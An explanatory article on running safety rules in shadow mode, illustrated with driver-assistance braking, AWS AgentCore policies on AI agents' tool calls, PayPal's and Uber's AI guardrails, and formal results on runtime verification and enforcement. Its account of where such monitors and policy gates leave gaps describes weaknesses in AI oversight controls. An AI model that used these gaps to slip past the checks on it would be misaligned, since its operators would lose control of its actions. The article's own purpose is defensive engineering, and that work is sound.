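# Shadow mode for safety constraints in autonomous systems: computing a rule without enforcing it

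## What it means to compute a safety rule without enforcing it

In shadow mode, an autonomous system runs a safety rule on live inputs without enforcing it. A component in a vehicle, robot or software agent works out what the rule would require and logs the answer, which has no effect on the brakes, the payment system or whatever else the rule might control. Engineers use the log to estimate how often the rule would intervene, and how often it would do so wrongly, before enforcing it. In software products, shadow mode is also called log-only, report-only, observe or passive mode.

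In a car driven by a person, the computer might have a rule that sets a minimum distance to whatever lies ahead, depending on speed. When the gap falls below that minimum, the computer logs "would brake now" but does not brake. Tesla described a rule much like this in September 2016, in a text that appears in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016). The car would "silently compare when it would have braked to the driver action" and send the result to the company.

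A customer-service agent, a program that answers customers and can issue refunds, might have a rule that caps refunds at $500. If a customer asks for $700 in shadow mode, the system logs "would deny" and the customer still gets the $700. *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS) to the language its customers use to write such rules, includes a refund tool with this limit as an example. The Japanese cloud firm Classmethod tested the log-only setting on a similar tool in *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*. The tester requested a $2,000 refund that the rule should have denied, and the tool reported that it had processed the refund successfully.

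### The terms, in the two examples

A safety constraint, or rule, is a condition that a system's state or proposed action must meet. The minimum distance constrains the car's state, and the refund cap constrains an action that the agent proposes. Evaluation means computing whether the constraint holds and what it would require. The monitor is the component that does this while the system runs. Enforcement means changing, delaying or blocking the system's action because of the result. An intervention is the specific step taken to enforce a rule when it is triggered, such as hard braking in the car, a refusal in the refund tool, or a reset or handover to a person in other systems.

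Most real systems run several rules at once and already enforce some of them. An active rule is one the system enforces, and a candidate rule is one it runs in shadow mode. Promotion means moving a candidate rule to enforcement. The mode switch is the setting that determines whether the system enforces a rule's result.

A candidate rule can fire even when enforcing it would make no difference to the decision. Suppose the refund tool already enforces a rule against refunds without a receipt, and a customer with no receipt asks for $700. The candidate $500 cap fires, but the active rule refuses the refund anyway. If the customer has a receipt, the refund goes through, though the cap would have stopped it if enforced. This second case is a decision flip, meaning that enforcing the candidate rule would have changed the decision. In the car, a "would brake" entry logged while the driver was already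 braking just as hard is a firing without a flip.

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* uses the number of flips, or decisions that would change if the rule were enforced, as the main signal for promoting a rule to enforcement. A sustained zero means that enforcing the rule will not block current traffic, but it is little evidence of whether the rule is useful. For example, a rule against a rare kind of fraud will also show zero flips in a month without that fraud.

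### Where shadow mode cuts the path from sensing to action

Both examples follow the same four steps.

| Step | Braking rule | Refund rule |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Sensors measure speed and the distance to the object ahead | A request for a $700 refund arrives |
| Evaluate | The monitor compares the distance with the minimum for that speed | The monitor compares $700 with the $500 cap |
| Decide | The computer settles whether to brake, given every active rule and the driver's own input | The system settles whether to allow the refund, given every active rule |
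| Act | The brakes engage, or do not | The tool pays, or refuses |

Shadow mode still observes and evaluates, but it breaks the link to action at one of two points, either between evaluation and decision or between decision and action. AWS's product offers both. A switch on each rule keeps that rule's result out of the decision, while the other rules still apply. A switch on the whole rule engine lets the engine reach a full decision, but the gateway in front of the agent's tools does not enforce it, so no rule takes effect, even if it is marked as active. The $700 refund goes through in either case, but the engine-wide switch also lets through every other request the rules would have blocked.

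Driving researchers usually describe shadow mode as disconnecting the driving function from the actuators, the parts that steer, brake and accelerate. *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021), a paper on finding test scenarios for automated driving, describes a validation method in which the function receives real sensor data from the car but cannot control its actuators. A person drives, and the method compares what the person did with what the function would have done.

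In shadow mode, the output of the component under test does not affect what happens next, which engineers call open loop. The log therefore cannot show how events would have unfolded if the rule had been enforced. After the computer logs "would brake now", the next sensor reading comes from a car that did not brake. If the car had braked, it would have been slower and further back, and the rule might not have triggered again, or the driver behind might have hit the car. Similarly, a customer who is refused a $700 refund may come back with two requests for $350, but a refund log from a period when the cap was not enforced won't show that response. In closed-loop testing, the component's output does affect later events. *A Needle in a Haystack* treats closing the loop as necessary for a reliable safety assessment.

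### The two errors

A rule can trigger when no intervention was needed (a false alarm) or fail to trigger when one was (a miss). If the rule has an adjustable threshold, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other. For example, a longer minimum distance makes a car brake for more objects that posed no danger, while a shorter one makes it brake too late for some that did. Similarly, for rules that block a request when a classifier's confidence score passes a threshold, AWS says that setting the threshold too low blocks legitimate requests and setting it too high may let threats through.

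A shadow log records when a rule fired but not whether it was right to fire, so that label has to come from elsewhere. Tesla proposed to get it from drivers. If several cars passed safely over or under an object that looked dangerous on radar, the company would add the object to a whitelist. AWS suggests using requests that people have already marked as benign or malicious or, failing that, having a reviewer read samples. The samples should include requests with low scores as well as high ones, because any malicious requests the rule missed will be among those on which it never fired.

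A false alarm from a braking rule can be dangerous, even though it errs on the side of caution. Tesla gives the example of a discarded soda can, whose concave bottom can look like a large obstacle on radar, and warns that needless braking would "at best be very annoying and at worst cause injury."

Records from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, support this. In May 2026 Hyundai decided to recall 421,078 vehicles because their collision-avoidance system could brake earlier than drivers expected. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026) attributes the problem to conservative tuning of the camera software. Hyundai had received 376 reports, including four about crashes in which a following vehicle rear-ended the braking one, with four alleged injuries. Hyundai estimates that 1% of the recalled vehicles have the defect.

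Heavy trucks have a similar problem. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) concerns an estimated 250,000 Daimler trucks whose emergency braking may react to objects it has misidentified. Investigators reviewed 347 reports that may relate to the fault, 24 of which involved a crash. Daimler says the vast majority of these false activations are very brief and slow the truck by about five miles per hour. Both files show that a rule that triggers too readily can cause crashes, but neither gives the number of crashes the same systems prevented, so we cannot tell from them whether the braking did more harm than good.

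A false alarm in the refund tool costs money and damages goodwill. The tool refuses a customer with a valid claim for $700, who may then wait a long time for a person who can overrule it. Some false alarms come from mistakes in how the rule is written. AWS's sample requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the code beneath it permits only amounts below 500. If a business enforced that code, the tool would refuse a refund of exactly $500, which the business meant to allow. A log of would-be refusals would reveal the mistake the first time a customer asked for $500 back, and the customer would still get the refund.

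### From old logs to full enforcement

Shadow mode is usually one stage in a longer rollout. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives a typical order: tests on held-out scenarios, stress tests in a simulator, replay in a software copy of the system, shadow mode beside the controller already in service, a limited live trial, and full deployment. Rollouts of safety rules often add a stage in which the rule triggers a warning to a person.

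Replay means feeding old recordings to the rule. It is inexpensive and endangers nobody, and an engineer can try many thresholds on the same recording. But the recordings may lack an input that the rule needs or predate a change in traffic.

Shadow mode adds current inputs and live timing, and *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) offers some evidence that this matters. The paper reports experiments on software upgrades for embodied agents, which are AI systems that control a body such as a robot's. Shadow runs caught 8 cases of unstable retrying and 17 cases of drift from policy per experimental run that tests in an isolated environment had missed. The retry faults appeared only under live timing. The isolated tests did catch every case in which an upgrade had made the agent worse at recovering from failure. These results come from one case study, and the proportions may well differ in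 other systems.

The rule protects nobody during the shadow stage. If the car is about to hit something and the driver has not noticed, the computer logs "would brake now" but does not brake, so the car crashes.

In warning mode, the system alerts a person when the rule fires and leaves the decision to them. The car chimes and the driver decides whether to brake, or the refund tool flags the $700 request and a supervisor decides whether to release it. This gives some protection and produces a human judgement each time the rule fires. But warnings change the behaviour being studied, because a driver who hears a chime brakes sooner. People also tend to ignore warnings after many false alarms, so they may trust the rule less than it deserves by the time it is enforced.

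Next comes enforcement on a small share of cases, which software engineers call a canary. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), a paper on oversight of business AI systems, gives the example of a new version that handles ten percent of live traffic while the old one handles the rest. If the new version does worse over a monitoring period, it is rolled back automatically. The argument for this stage is that a fix can do well on a curated test set and still fail on unusual real documents. A canary also tests a safety rule in a closed loop, where people react to what the rule does. Refused customers respond to the refusal, and drivers behind respond to the braking. However, real people bear the errors, and the share may be too small to contain the rare case that matters.

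Tesla released new Autopilot software in stages at the turn of 2017. Morris (2017), writing in *Fortune*, reported that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, planned to send the software to 1,000 cars, wait for problems, and send it to the rest of the fleet a week later. The wider release came late, and according to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, the software at first ran only in shadow mode on the other cars. Tesla's 2016 plan for radar braking limited both the reach and the force of the intervention. The car would begin with mild braking once the data showed that false alarms would be rare, and would brake at full strength only when about 99.99% certain of a collision.

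Under full enforcement, the system gains the rule's protection but also acts on every remaining false alarm. It also loses evidence, because once the tool refuses all refunds above $500, nobody can observe how those refunds would have turned out. Enforcement is easier to reverse in some systems than in others. AWS lets a customer return an active rule to log-only mode with a single setting. Hyundai's reports began in October 2024, it decided on a recall in May 2026, and each owner must bring the car to a dealer for the remedy.

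### Where the idea and the name come from

The separation of deciding from enforcing, on which shadow mode depends, is older than the name "shadow mode". *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) describes how a computer network should control access to its resources. It distinguishes a policy decision point, where the system makes a decision, from a policy enforcement point, where it carries the decision out. Yavatkar (1998) had already used both terms in a draft with the same title. The framework was not shadow mode, because the enforcement point had to apply the decisions, but an engineer can disconnect the two functions once they are in separate components.

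The idea of separating a rule's computation from its enforcement came from operating-system security. SELinux, a security system for Linux, has a permissive mode in which it acts as if it were enforcing its rules and logs each denial, but blocks nothing, as Red Hat's *SELinux States and Modes* explains. Red Hat's *Permissive Domains* describes a later refinement that makes a single process permissive while the rest of the machine stays under enforcement. The separation can be incomplete, since Gentoo Wiki's *Permissive versus enforcing* cautions that programs aware of SELinux may still behave differently.

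Carmakers took up the phrase "shadow mode" in 2016. *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (Chapman, 2016) reported that October that Tesla's new self-driving system would run in this mode to collect data on when it might have avoided or caused accidents if it had been in control. Musk hoped to gather enough data to convince regulators, at which point, he said, "we can allow it to take action."

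The term "shadow" has no settled meaning, and one use reverses the roles of person and software. DeKort (2019), in *End Public 'Shadow' Driving!*, used "shadow driving" for road tests in which the software drives and a person in the driver's seat watches, ready to take over. DeKort objected to the assumption that the person can react fast enough, a worry that does not arise when the person drives and the software only keeps a log. In *Stepping Out of the Shadows* (2024), "shadow mode" is a training method in which a learning program works beside an older controller and some of the program's chosen actions reach the real system. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide for automated software workflows, uses "staged" for a preview of what a workflow would do and "shadow evaluation" for real changes to a target outside production. Readers told that a system ran "in shadow" therefore need to find out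 who or what had control.

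## Documented designs for keeping evaluation apart from action

A candidate rule in shadow mode runs inside a system that is doing real work, so its builders have to keep its result from reaching that work. A sound design has five properties:

- The candidate rule does not change any live decision.
- It does not change live state, such as the spending counters and session histories that active rules read.
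- It does not delay live requests or control signals.
- It receives the same inputs that it would receive under enforcement.
- Each log entry records the mode in force, so that a reader can tell a refusal from a would-be refusal.

Most published accounts of such designs are product manuals or papers by the engineers who built the systems, so they describe what the builders intended. A design documented as having all five properties can still fail in operation.

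### A tap with no way back

The strictest way to isolate a rule is to give it a copy of the inputs and no connection to anything that acts, as when engineers disconnect a driving function from the brakes.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan et al., 2026) describes a software version of this separation in PayPal's gateway for AI models. The gateway carries requests from more than 12,000 developers to models from several companies. PayPal built it on Envoy, an open-source proxy that receives requests and forwards them to the right server, and Envoy works with two helper programs. The control service checks who is asking, which models they may use and whether they have budget left. Envoy holds each request until the control service answers, and rejects the request if the service is down. The metrics service, which measures usage, gets only a copy of the traffic.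 Envoy does not wait for this service and keeps forwarding requests if it fails.

The metrics service is a tap, although it measures usage and does not evaluate a safety rule. An engineer could attach a candidate rule in the same way, and the rule could not block or delay requests. However, the metrics service comes after the control service in the chain, so a rule in that position would receive only requests that the control service had already approved and rewritten. This matters little if the rule is meant to block more requests, but a rule meant to permit something that PayPal now refuses would never receive the requests it is meant to permit.

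A tap also doesn't show how much delay the rule would add if it were enforced. The rule's speed doesn't affect anyone until the engineer enforces it by moving it to a point where the proxy waits for its result.

### Turning "deny" into "allow, would have denied"

Many systems evaluate the rule on the live path and override the result at the last step. Fairvisor, which limits how often clients may call a service and how much they may spend, works this way. According to Fairvisor's *Shadow Mode*, every limit runs as usual, but if one returns a denial, a wrapper changes the action to "allow", sets a field called `would_reject` to true and keeps the original reason for the denial. The client gets an ordinary success response, without the retry headers that normally accompany a denial. The log entry records that the rule ran in shadow mode.

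The same limit code runs in both modes, so a shadow result should match what enforcement would have produced from the same inputs. But the isolation depends on the wrapper. The path to the client is still in place, so an error in the last step can block a real request.

PayPal's gateway applies its spending limits similarly, with the mode switch as one of the inputs to the decision. The decision code only computes an answer, and the gateway updates counters and sends emails separately. In the simplified version that Sasidharan and colleagues print, the code returns "block" only if a user has reached a limit and the switch is set to enforce. In shadow mode it still computes how much of each limit the user has used.

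Errors need the same treatment as denials. If the gateway cannot evaluate a spending rule, it denies the request when enforcing but only logs the error in shadow mode. Otherwise, a candidate rule that crashed could block live traffic without ever returning a denial.

### Candidate rules beside active ones

A team that already enforces some rules usually wants to keep them in force while it tests new ones. An access filter in Envoy accepts both an enforced set of rules and a shadow set. Envoy's *Role Based Access Control (RBAC) Network Filter* lists four counters: requests allowed, requests denied, requests the shadow rules would have allowed, and requests they would have denied.

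These totals do not show how much the two sets overlap. Suppose the active rules denied 30 requests and the shadow rules would have denied 40. Enforcing the shadow rules as well would block 10 more requests if the 40 include all 30, or 40 more if the sets have none in common. To measure the overlap, the system has to compare the decisions request by request.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy, the AWS product behind the refund examples in the previous section, makes that comparison. It became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A customer places a gateway between its AI agents and the tools they call, and attaches a policy engine that checks each call against the customer's rules, which AWS calls policies. The check happens outside the agent's code, so a bug in that code cannot switch it off.

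Each rule either permits or forbids something. According to AWS, the engine allows a request if at least one matching rule permits it and none forbids it. It denies all other requests, including those that no rule matches.

For each request, the engine first computes a decision from the active rules alone. It also evaluates the log-only rules on the same request and reports their results separately. The gateway then carries out the decision, or only records it if the whole engine is in log-only mode. Log-only mode can be set for a single rule or for the whole engine, which gives four combinations of settings.

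| | Engine set to ENFORCE | Engine set to LOG_ONLY |
|---|---|---|
| Rule set to ACTIVE | The rule counts towards the decision, and the gateway carries the decision out | The rule counts towards the decision, but the gateway only logs the decision |
| Rule set to LOG_ONLY | The engine logs what the rule would have done, and the active rules still apply | The engine logs what the rule would have done, and no rule takes effect |

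The labels are easy to misread because an engine-wide setting in the gateway's configuration overrides a rule's ACTIVE label. In an AWS sample listing, a log-only rule also has "ACTIVE" in a separate status field.

New rules default to ACTIVE, so a rule is enforced if someone forgets to choose its mode. PayPal's spending rules are also on by default, because a cap that someone forgot to enable would silently do nothing. But a separate switch at PayPal controls whether any enabled rule can block.

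### What AgentCore counts

For log-only rules, AgentCore publishes counts of the requests on which a rule matched, the requests on which it would have changed the decision, and the requests for which the engine did not finish evaluating those rules.

Suppose a shop's active rules permit refunds only with a receipt, and a log-only rule forbids refunds above $500. Of 1,000 requests in a week, 40 exceed $500, and 25 of those come without a receipt. The log-only rule matches all 40, but enforcing it would change only 15 decisions, because the active rules already deny the other 25.

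Incomplete evaluations can hide both matches and flips, so a zero count of either is reliable only if the count of incomplete evaluations is also at or near zero. AgentCore also lists at most 1,000 matches and 1,000 flips per request, and AWS tells customers with very many log-only rules to use the aggregate counts.

A flip is measured against the engine's computed decision, which in the log-only engine mode may differ from what happened. If a customer without a receipt asks for $700, the engine denies the request, so no flip is recorded for the $500 cap. But the gateway does not enforce the denial, and the customer gets the money.

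In Classmethod's test, the ordinary log entries for the $2,000 refund looked the same as those for a permitted $500 refund. Only the trace, a more detailed record that the tester had to turn on, showed the decision "DENY", the reason for it and the engine's log-only mode. Under enforcement, the ordinary log recorded a denial as an error.

### The flip test and its limit

AWS describes the flip test in words. In pseudocode, it amounts to this:

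```
decide(rules, request):
    matching = the rules whose conditions the request meets
    if matching contains a forbid: return DENY
    if matching contains a permit: return ALLOW
    return DENY

live = decide(active, request)
for each candidate c that matches the request:
    matches[c] += 1
    if decide(active + {c}, request) != live:
        flips[c] += 1
```

The engine tests each candidate rule with all the active rules but none of the other candidates, so the results can mislead a team that plans to promote several candidates.

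Suppose the shop's active rules permit only senior staff to issue refunds. The shop is testing two candidate rules. P permits trainees to issue refunds, and F forbids refunds on gift cards. Senior staff never deal with gift cards. A trainee asks to issue a gift-card refund, which matches both P and F. No active rule permits the request, so the engine denies it by default.

| Candidates added to the active rules | Decision on the trainee's request |
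|---|---|
| None | Deny |
| P | Allow |
| F | Deny |
| P and F | Deny |

P counts as a flip because adding it turns the denial into a permission. F doesn't, because the request is denied with or without it. If the shop promotes both, the engine still denies the refund, even though P counted as a flip, because a forbid overrides a permit. If the shop promotes P alone, trainees start issuing gift-card refunds. If it later promotes F, relying on the earlier result that F changed nothing, F will block those refunds.

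According to AWS, a rule with a sustained zero will not block current traffic. That held for F at the time of the measurement, when no gift-card refunds were getting through, but it stops holding once P is active. If F stays in log-only mode after P's promotion, it will begin to report flips, because the engine now tests it against active rules that include P. A team that promotes rules one at a time should therefore restart the observation period for the remaining candidates after each promotion.

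Because of how AgentCore combines rules, if no candidate flips any request by itself, promoting all of them together would not have flipped any of those requests either. New rules can turn an allowed request into a denied one only if one of them forbids it, and that rule would have shown a flip by itself. They can turn a denied request into an allowed one only if one of them permits it and no rule forbids it, and that permit would also have shown a flip by itself. A candidate's count of zero flips is unreliable only when another candidate has flips, as P does.

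The test also covers only the addition of rules. Suppose the shop enforces a $500 cap and wants to raise it to $800. It keeps the $500 cap active and runs a rule denying refunds above $800 in log-only mode. The new rule will never report a flip, because the old cap already denies everything the new one would. Yet replacing the old cap with the new one would let through every refund between $500 and $800 that the other rules permit. The flip count misses these refunds because the engine never computes a decision without the old cap.

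Adding flip counts across rules can also overstate how many actions the rules would block together. If two candidate rules both forbid the same allowed refund, each counts as a flip, but enforcing both rules would block only one refund.

"Zero flips" means that adding this one rule to the rules then active would not have changed the decision on any request the engine fully evaluated during the observation period. The result does not cover new kinds of request, later changes to the active rules, or edits to the candidate rule. The match count helps to interpret it. A rule with no matches is untested, while a rule with many matches and no flips duplicates what the active rules already do.

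Comparing whole sets of rules can avoid the problems with P and F, and with the raised cap. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) proposes this for a research system that decides whether to allow an AI agent's action, send it to a person for review or deny it. Before promotion, the team reruns a fixed collection of past cases against the complete candidate set and lists every case that it newly allows, sends to review or denies. Ten candidates can form 1,023 combinations, but the team needs to test only the one it plans to enforce. Like any replay, this can miss recent changes in traffic.

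### Counters, histories and delays

Limits on spending or the number of requests depend on running totals, so they are harder to isolate. If an active limit and a candidate limit both add to the same counter, each request counts twice and the active limit blocks people at half the intended level.

Fairvisor prevents this by storing shadow counters under separate names, so a rule starts with fresh counters when it moves from shadow to enforcement. Suppose a customer has spent $90 under a shadow limit of $100 when the team promotes the limit. The customer can now spend another $100 before Fairvisor blocks anything. The first enforced period will therefore have fewer refusals than the team would expect from the shadow log.

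PayPal's gateway takes the opposite approach. It records every user's spending on every model in each day, week and month, whether or not any rule uses the figure. A budget rule then adds up the records it needs:

utilisation = spending so far in the period on the models that the rule covers ÷ the rule's limit

The rule blocks requests when utilisation (spending divided by the cap) reaches 1. Because the spending records already exist, a new rule also counts spending that predates it. If an administrator enables a $200 monthly cap on the 20th, a developer who has already spent $230 that month has a utilisation of 1.15, and the gateway blocks their next request. Sasidharan and colleagues give this as the reason new controls go through shadow mode or a pilot first. An administrator can also use the shared records to test a draft rule on current spending before enabling it.

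The shared counters do not break isolation here, because evaluating a rule only reads them. Active and candidate rules can therefore share state, as long as the candidates do not write to anything the active rules depend on.

AgentCore's temporal policies, which are rules that depend on what an agent did earlier in a session, are a harder case. Customers can run these in log-only mode too. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the session history records a permitted action as a response once it completes, and a denied action as an error. A candidate rule in log-only mode denies nothing, so the history includes actions that the rule would have stopped.

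A banking example in AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) shows how this can distort the log. The bank limits an agent's trades to $60,000 per session. The agent makes trades of $15,000 and $22,000, and a third trade of $30,000 would take the total to $67,000. Suppose the agent also asks for a fourth trade of $10,000, and the rule counts only completed trades.

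| Trade | Total under enforcement | Enforced decision | Total in shadow mode | Logged decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $15,000 | Allow | $15,000 | Would allow |
| $22,000 | $37,000 | Allow | $37,000 | Would allow |
| $30,000 | $37,000, as the trade does not go through | Deny | $67,000 | Would deny |
| $10,000 | $47,000 | Allow | $77,000 | Would deny |

The shadow log contains two would-be denials, but enforcement would have produced only one, even if the agent had made the same four requests. An agent might well act differently after a refusal. A rule whose past decisions are among its inputs cannot receive the same inputs in shadow mode as under enforcement. Keeping a separate history that omits the third trade would correct the total, but the agent's requests would still come from a session in which that trade went through.

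Temporal rules may also disturb live traffic. When a customer adds or changes one, AgentCore ends the engine's open temporal sessions. The next request in such a session fails, and the agent has to start a new session with an empty history. An earlier approval would then no longer satisfy an active rule that requires a person to approve a large trade. The manual mentions no exception for log-only rules, and AWS's guarantee for them concerns the decision each request receives. If there is no exception, adding a log-only rule can interrupt working agents and erase history that active rules need.

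According to the AWS manual, requests without a session identifier fail once an engine contains a temporal rule, but according to the August 2026 AWS article, AgentCore will generate the missing identifier. A customer would have to test to find out which is right.

The remaining way a shadow rule can affect users is by slowing responses. AgentCore's gateway evaluates all rules, including log-only ones, before it returns a response, so a slow candidate rule could delay a request that it cannot deny. AWS publishes the evaluation time for temporal rules, so customers can compare it before and after adding a candidate rule.

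When the rule is an AI model, heavier load adds to the delay. Uber's Persona Guardrail uses a language model to check whether requests to a customer-facing agent, and the agent's answers, fall within the agent's job. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, measured the time per check on a single accelerator chip. At five checks per second, 99% finished within 77 milliseconds. At 50 per second, 99% finished within 104 milliseconds, above the team's target of 100. A shadow rule on the same chip would add load and slow the enforced checks. Uber runs new policies on only a sample of live traffic, which keeps the extra load small.

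### From candidate to active rule

PayPal, Uber and the VeriWeave authors each describe a full route from a draft rule to enforcement.

| | PayPal's gateway | Persona Guardrail | VeriWeave Govern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before shadow mode | Optional dry run of the rule on current spending | Clone the policy, revise the clone, test it on held-out examples, have a person review it | Observe: log the agent's actions without computing decisions |
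| Shadow mode | Compute spending against the new limits and block nothing | Evaluate sampled traffic and compare the results with the active policy | Compute decisions and have reviewers inspect mismatches with existing practice |
| Partial enforcement | Enforce on pilot groups of users | Enforce in a limited rollout | Selective: enforce narrow allow and deny rules for well-understood actions |
| Full enforcement | Enforce for everyone | Make the candidate the active policy | Broad: extend coverage once the team understands the changed decisions and the review load |

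The two designs differ most in their partial stage. PayPal's pilots limit who is subject to a new rule, so a mistake affects few people, but in every case the rule covers. VeriWeave's selective stage limits which actions are subject to enforcement, so a mistake can affect everyone, but only in cases the team considered clear-cut. VeriWeave also starts with a separate observing stage, which lets a team find out whether the system can describe the agent's actions in its own categories before anyone relies on its decisions.

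Persona Guardrail has the strictest control over what the team promotes. Applying a policy copies its lists of allowed and blocked requests, and later edits do not change the copy. The same copy goes through shadow mode, limited enforcement and full enforcement. If performance gets worse, the team stops the rollout and keeps or restores the previous copy. The active policy stays in force throughout.

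AWS's instructions for choosing a threshold are looser. In its example, a customer runs a rule against violent content in log-only mode, where the rule fires if a classifier's confidence score exceeds 0.7. After studying the scores, the customer lowers the threshold to 0.65 and promotes the rule in the same command, so the 0.65 version goes live without ever having run in shadow mode. The flip count comes from the 0.7 version and leaves out requests that score between 0.65 and 0.7, which the new version can block. Running the 0.65 version in log-only mode first would include those requests in the count.

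AWS advises against switching an active rule back to log-only mode in production to retest it, because the rule then stops protecting anything. Uber avoids this by revising a clone instead. Its approach also avoids the problem with the raised refund cap, because it compares the complete candidate policy with the complete active one.

To find out which of the guardrail's decisions were right, Uber has a stronger AI model judge a sample of requests without access to those decisions. People then review the cases where the model and the guardrail disagree. They also review a sample of the cases where the two agree, because both can make the same mistake.

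Promotion from shadow mode to enforcement does not take effect immediately. AWS says a change of mode takes effect within a few seconds, so the time of the command does not show which mode applied to a request made in that interval. In PayPal's gateway, an administrator saves a change to a central store, and each running copy of the gateway fetches it later. If a copy cannot load the new rules, it keeps the last version that worked. The gateway therefore reports two version numbers, one for the saved rules and one for the rules it is enforcing. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues attach a fingerprint of the rule set to every decision and recommend keeping the same log format in every stage, so that a team can still compare its shadow results with results after enforcement.

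PayPal's shadow mode also serves partly as a warning, because users can see how much of a new limit they have consumed and may cut back before the limit can block anything. The log may therefore show fewer breaches than a hidden test would.

During an incident, such as a faulty rule blocking customers, a Fairvisor operator can switch every rule from enforcement to shadow mode at once. The operator enters a reason and an expiry time, and enforcement resumes automatically when the time runs out. AWS's description of its engine-wide switch includes no expiry, so an engine stays in log-only mode until someone changes it back.

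Little evidence shows how well these routes work. Pal and colleagues report that, in production, Persona Guardrail wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate interactions and wrongly allows fewer than 2% of those it should block. These figures describe the guardrail under enforcement, and they do not separately report how many errors the shadow stage caught. PayPal's paper recommends shadow mode from experience but does not report how many faults shadow mode found.

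VeriWeave calls its four stages "a practical sequence" and tests the system's decisions, but not the sequence itself. On 150 invented cases, two human reviewers would have allowed 80 actions, and the system sent 30 of those to a person for review. It wrongly allowed no actions. A shadow period could reveal such unnecessary referrals before they reached reviewers. VeriWeave warns that a team with too many cases to review may start to approve them mechanically or bypass the check.

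## Formal results on judging a system's behaviour and on changing it

A rule can be evaluated correctly in every log entry and still be impossible to enforce. Computer scientists distinguish judging a system's behaviour from changing it, and have proved which rules can be checked and which can be enforced. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier call the two runtime verification and runtime enforcement in *On the Expressiveness of some Runtime Validation Techniques*. These terms match evaluation and enforcement as defined earlier, and shadow mode is runtime verification of a rule that someone may later want to enforce.

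### Traces, safety and liveness

A trace is the sequence of actions or states that a system produces in one run. It can be infinite, because many systems are meant to run without end. A property is a rule that each trace satisfies or violates regardless of what happens in other runs.

A safety property is a rule that nothing bad ever happens. Every violation shows in some finite opening stretch of the trace, called a prefix, and nothing that follows can repair it. If P(σ) means that trace σ obeys the rule, the definition is:

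*If P(σ) is false, then σ has a finite prefix σ′ such that P(τ) is false for every trace τ that begins with σ′.*

The $500 refund cap is a safety property. Once the tool has paid out $700, the trace breaks the rule however the day continues.

A liveness property is a rule that something good eventually happens. Any finite trace can still turn out well:

*For every finite trace σ, some trace τ begins with σ and makes P(τ) true.*

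"The tool eventually pays every valid claim" is a liveness property. However long a customer has waited, the payment may still come tomorrow, so no finite log can show a violation. Adding a 30-day deadline makes it a safety property, because a log can show that a valid claim was still unpaid on day 31. Falcone and colleagues note that users mostly care about promises with a deadline.

*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* explains that a finite run can show that a system has violated a safety property, but in general can't show that the system satisfies it. A shadow log without violations therefore doesn't rule out a violation on the next request.

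Some rules compare runs, so they are not properties. Suppose a refund tool's decisions must not depend on a customer's nationality. A single refusal neither obeys nor breaks that rule, because compliance depends on what the tool would have done for a customer of another nationality. An analyst could look for a pattern in thousands of logged decisions, but a monitor that follows one run cannot identify a violation to block.

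### A monitor that can only halt the program

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked what a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and can only terminate the program. He showed that it can enforce nothing beyond safety properties. The argument has three steps:

- The monitor observes a single run, so the rule must be a property.
- The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a bad prefix pass in the hope that later steps will make it good.
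- The monitor has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps, so every violation must show in a finite prefix.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor is a small state machine with two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it checks each step before the program takes it. Reading a file moves the monitor to the second state, which has no transition for sending a message, so the monitor terminates the program if it then tries to send one.

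After Schneider's machine rejects a step, it has no state left, so it rejects everything that follows. This is the correct verdict on the trace, which nothing can repair, but it is useless as a count of interventions in shadow mode. An engineer who wants to know how many messages the rule would block has to decide what state the machine should be in after a violation that went ahead, a question that never arises under enforcement. The banking example in the previous section raises the same difficulty, because a trade that the rule would have stopped still counted towards the session's total.

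Schneider's result implies that a monitor can stop a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver the service, but can't make the seller deliver, because the seller may do nothing.

A halting monitor can also enforce a rule by enforcing a stricter one. For example, a business could keep nationality out of refund decisions by hiding from the tool every field that reveals it. But a stricter rule may forbid acceptable runs, and in the extreme case it forbids every run. An engineer who plans to enforce a stricter rule should therefore run that rule in shadow mode, because the original rule's log will understate how often the stricter one would block.

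The theory assumes that every relevant step reaches the monitor, including messages sent by routes the rule's author may have overlooked. It also assumes that the program cannot tamper with the monitor and that the monitor can stop the program. A shadow monitor also needs complete inputs and protection from tampering, but it never stops the program, so even a flawless shadow period does not test whether it could.

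### Monitors that hold back and add actions

Real monitors often do more than halt a program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions or insert new ones. They call an enforcer sound if everything it outputs obeys the rule, and transparent if it leaves runs that already obey the rule unchanged or equivalent in meaning. An enforcer that blocks everything is usually sound, but it is not transparent. In the terms used for braking and refunds, a miss violates soundness and a false alarm violates transparency.

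Edit automata can enforce every safety property that a halting monitor can, and some rules that are not safety properties. Suppose an agent that changes a database must eventually write an audit record. A halting monitor cannot enforce this rule, because the first change breaks it until the record is written, and stopping the agent there would also cut short runs in which the record comes later. An edit automaton holds the changes back while the agent carries on as if they had gone through. When the agent writes the record, the automaton releases the changes and the record together. If the agent never writes it, no changes reach the database, so the rule still holds.

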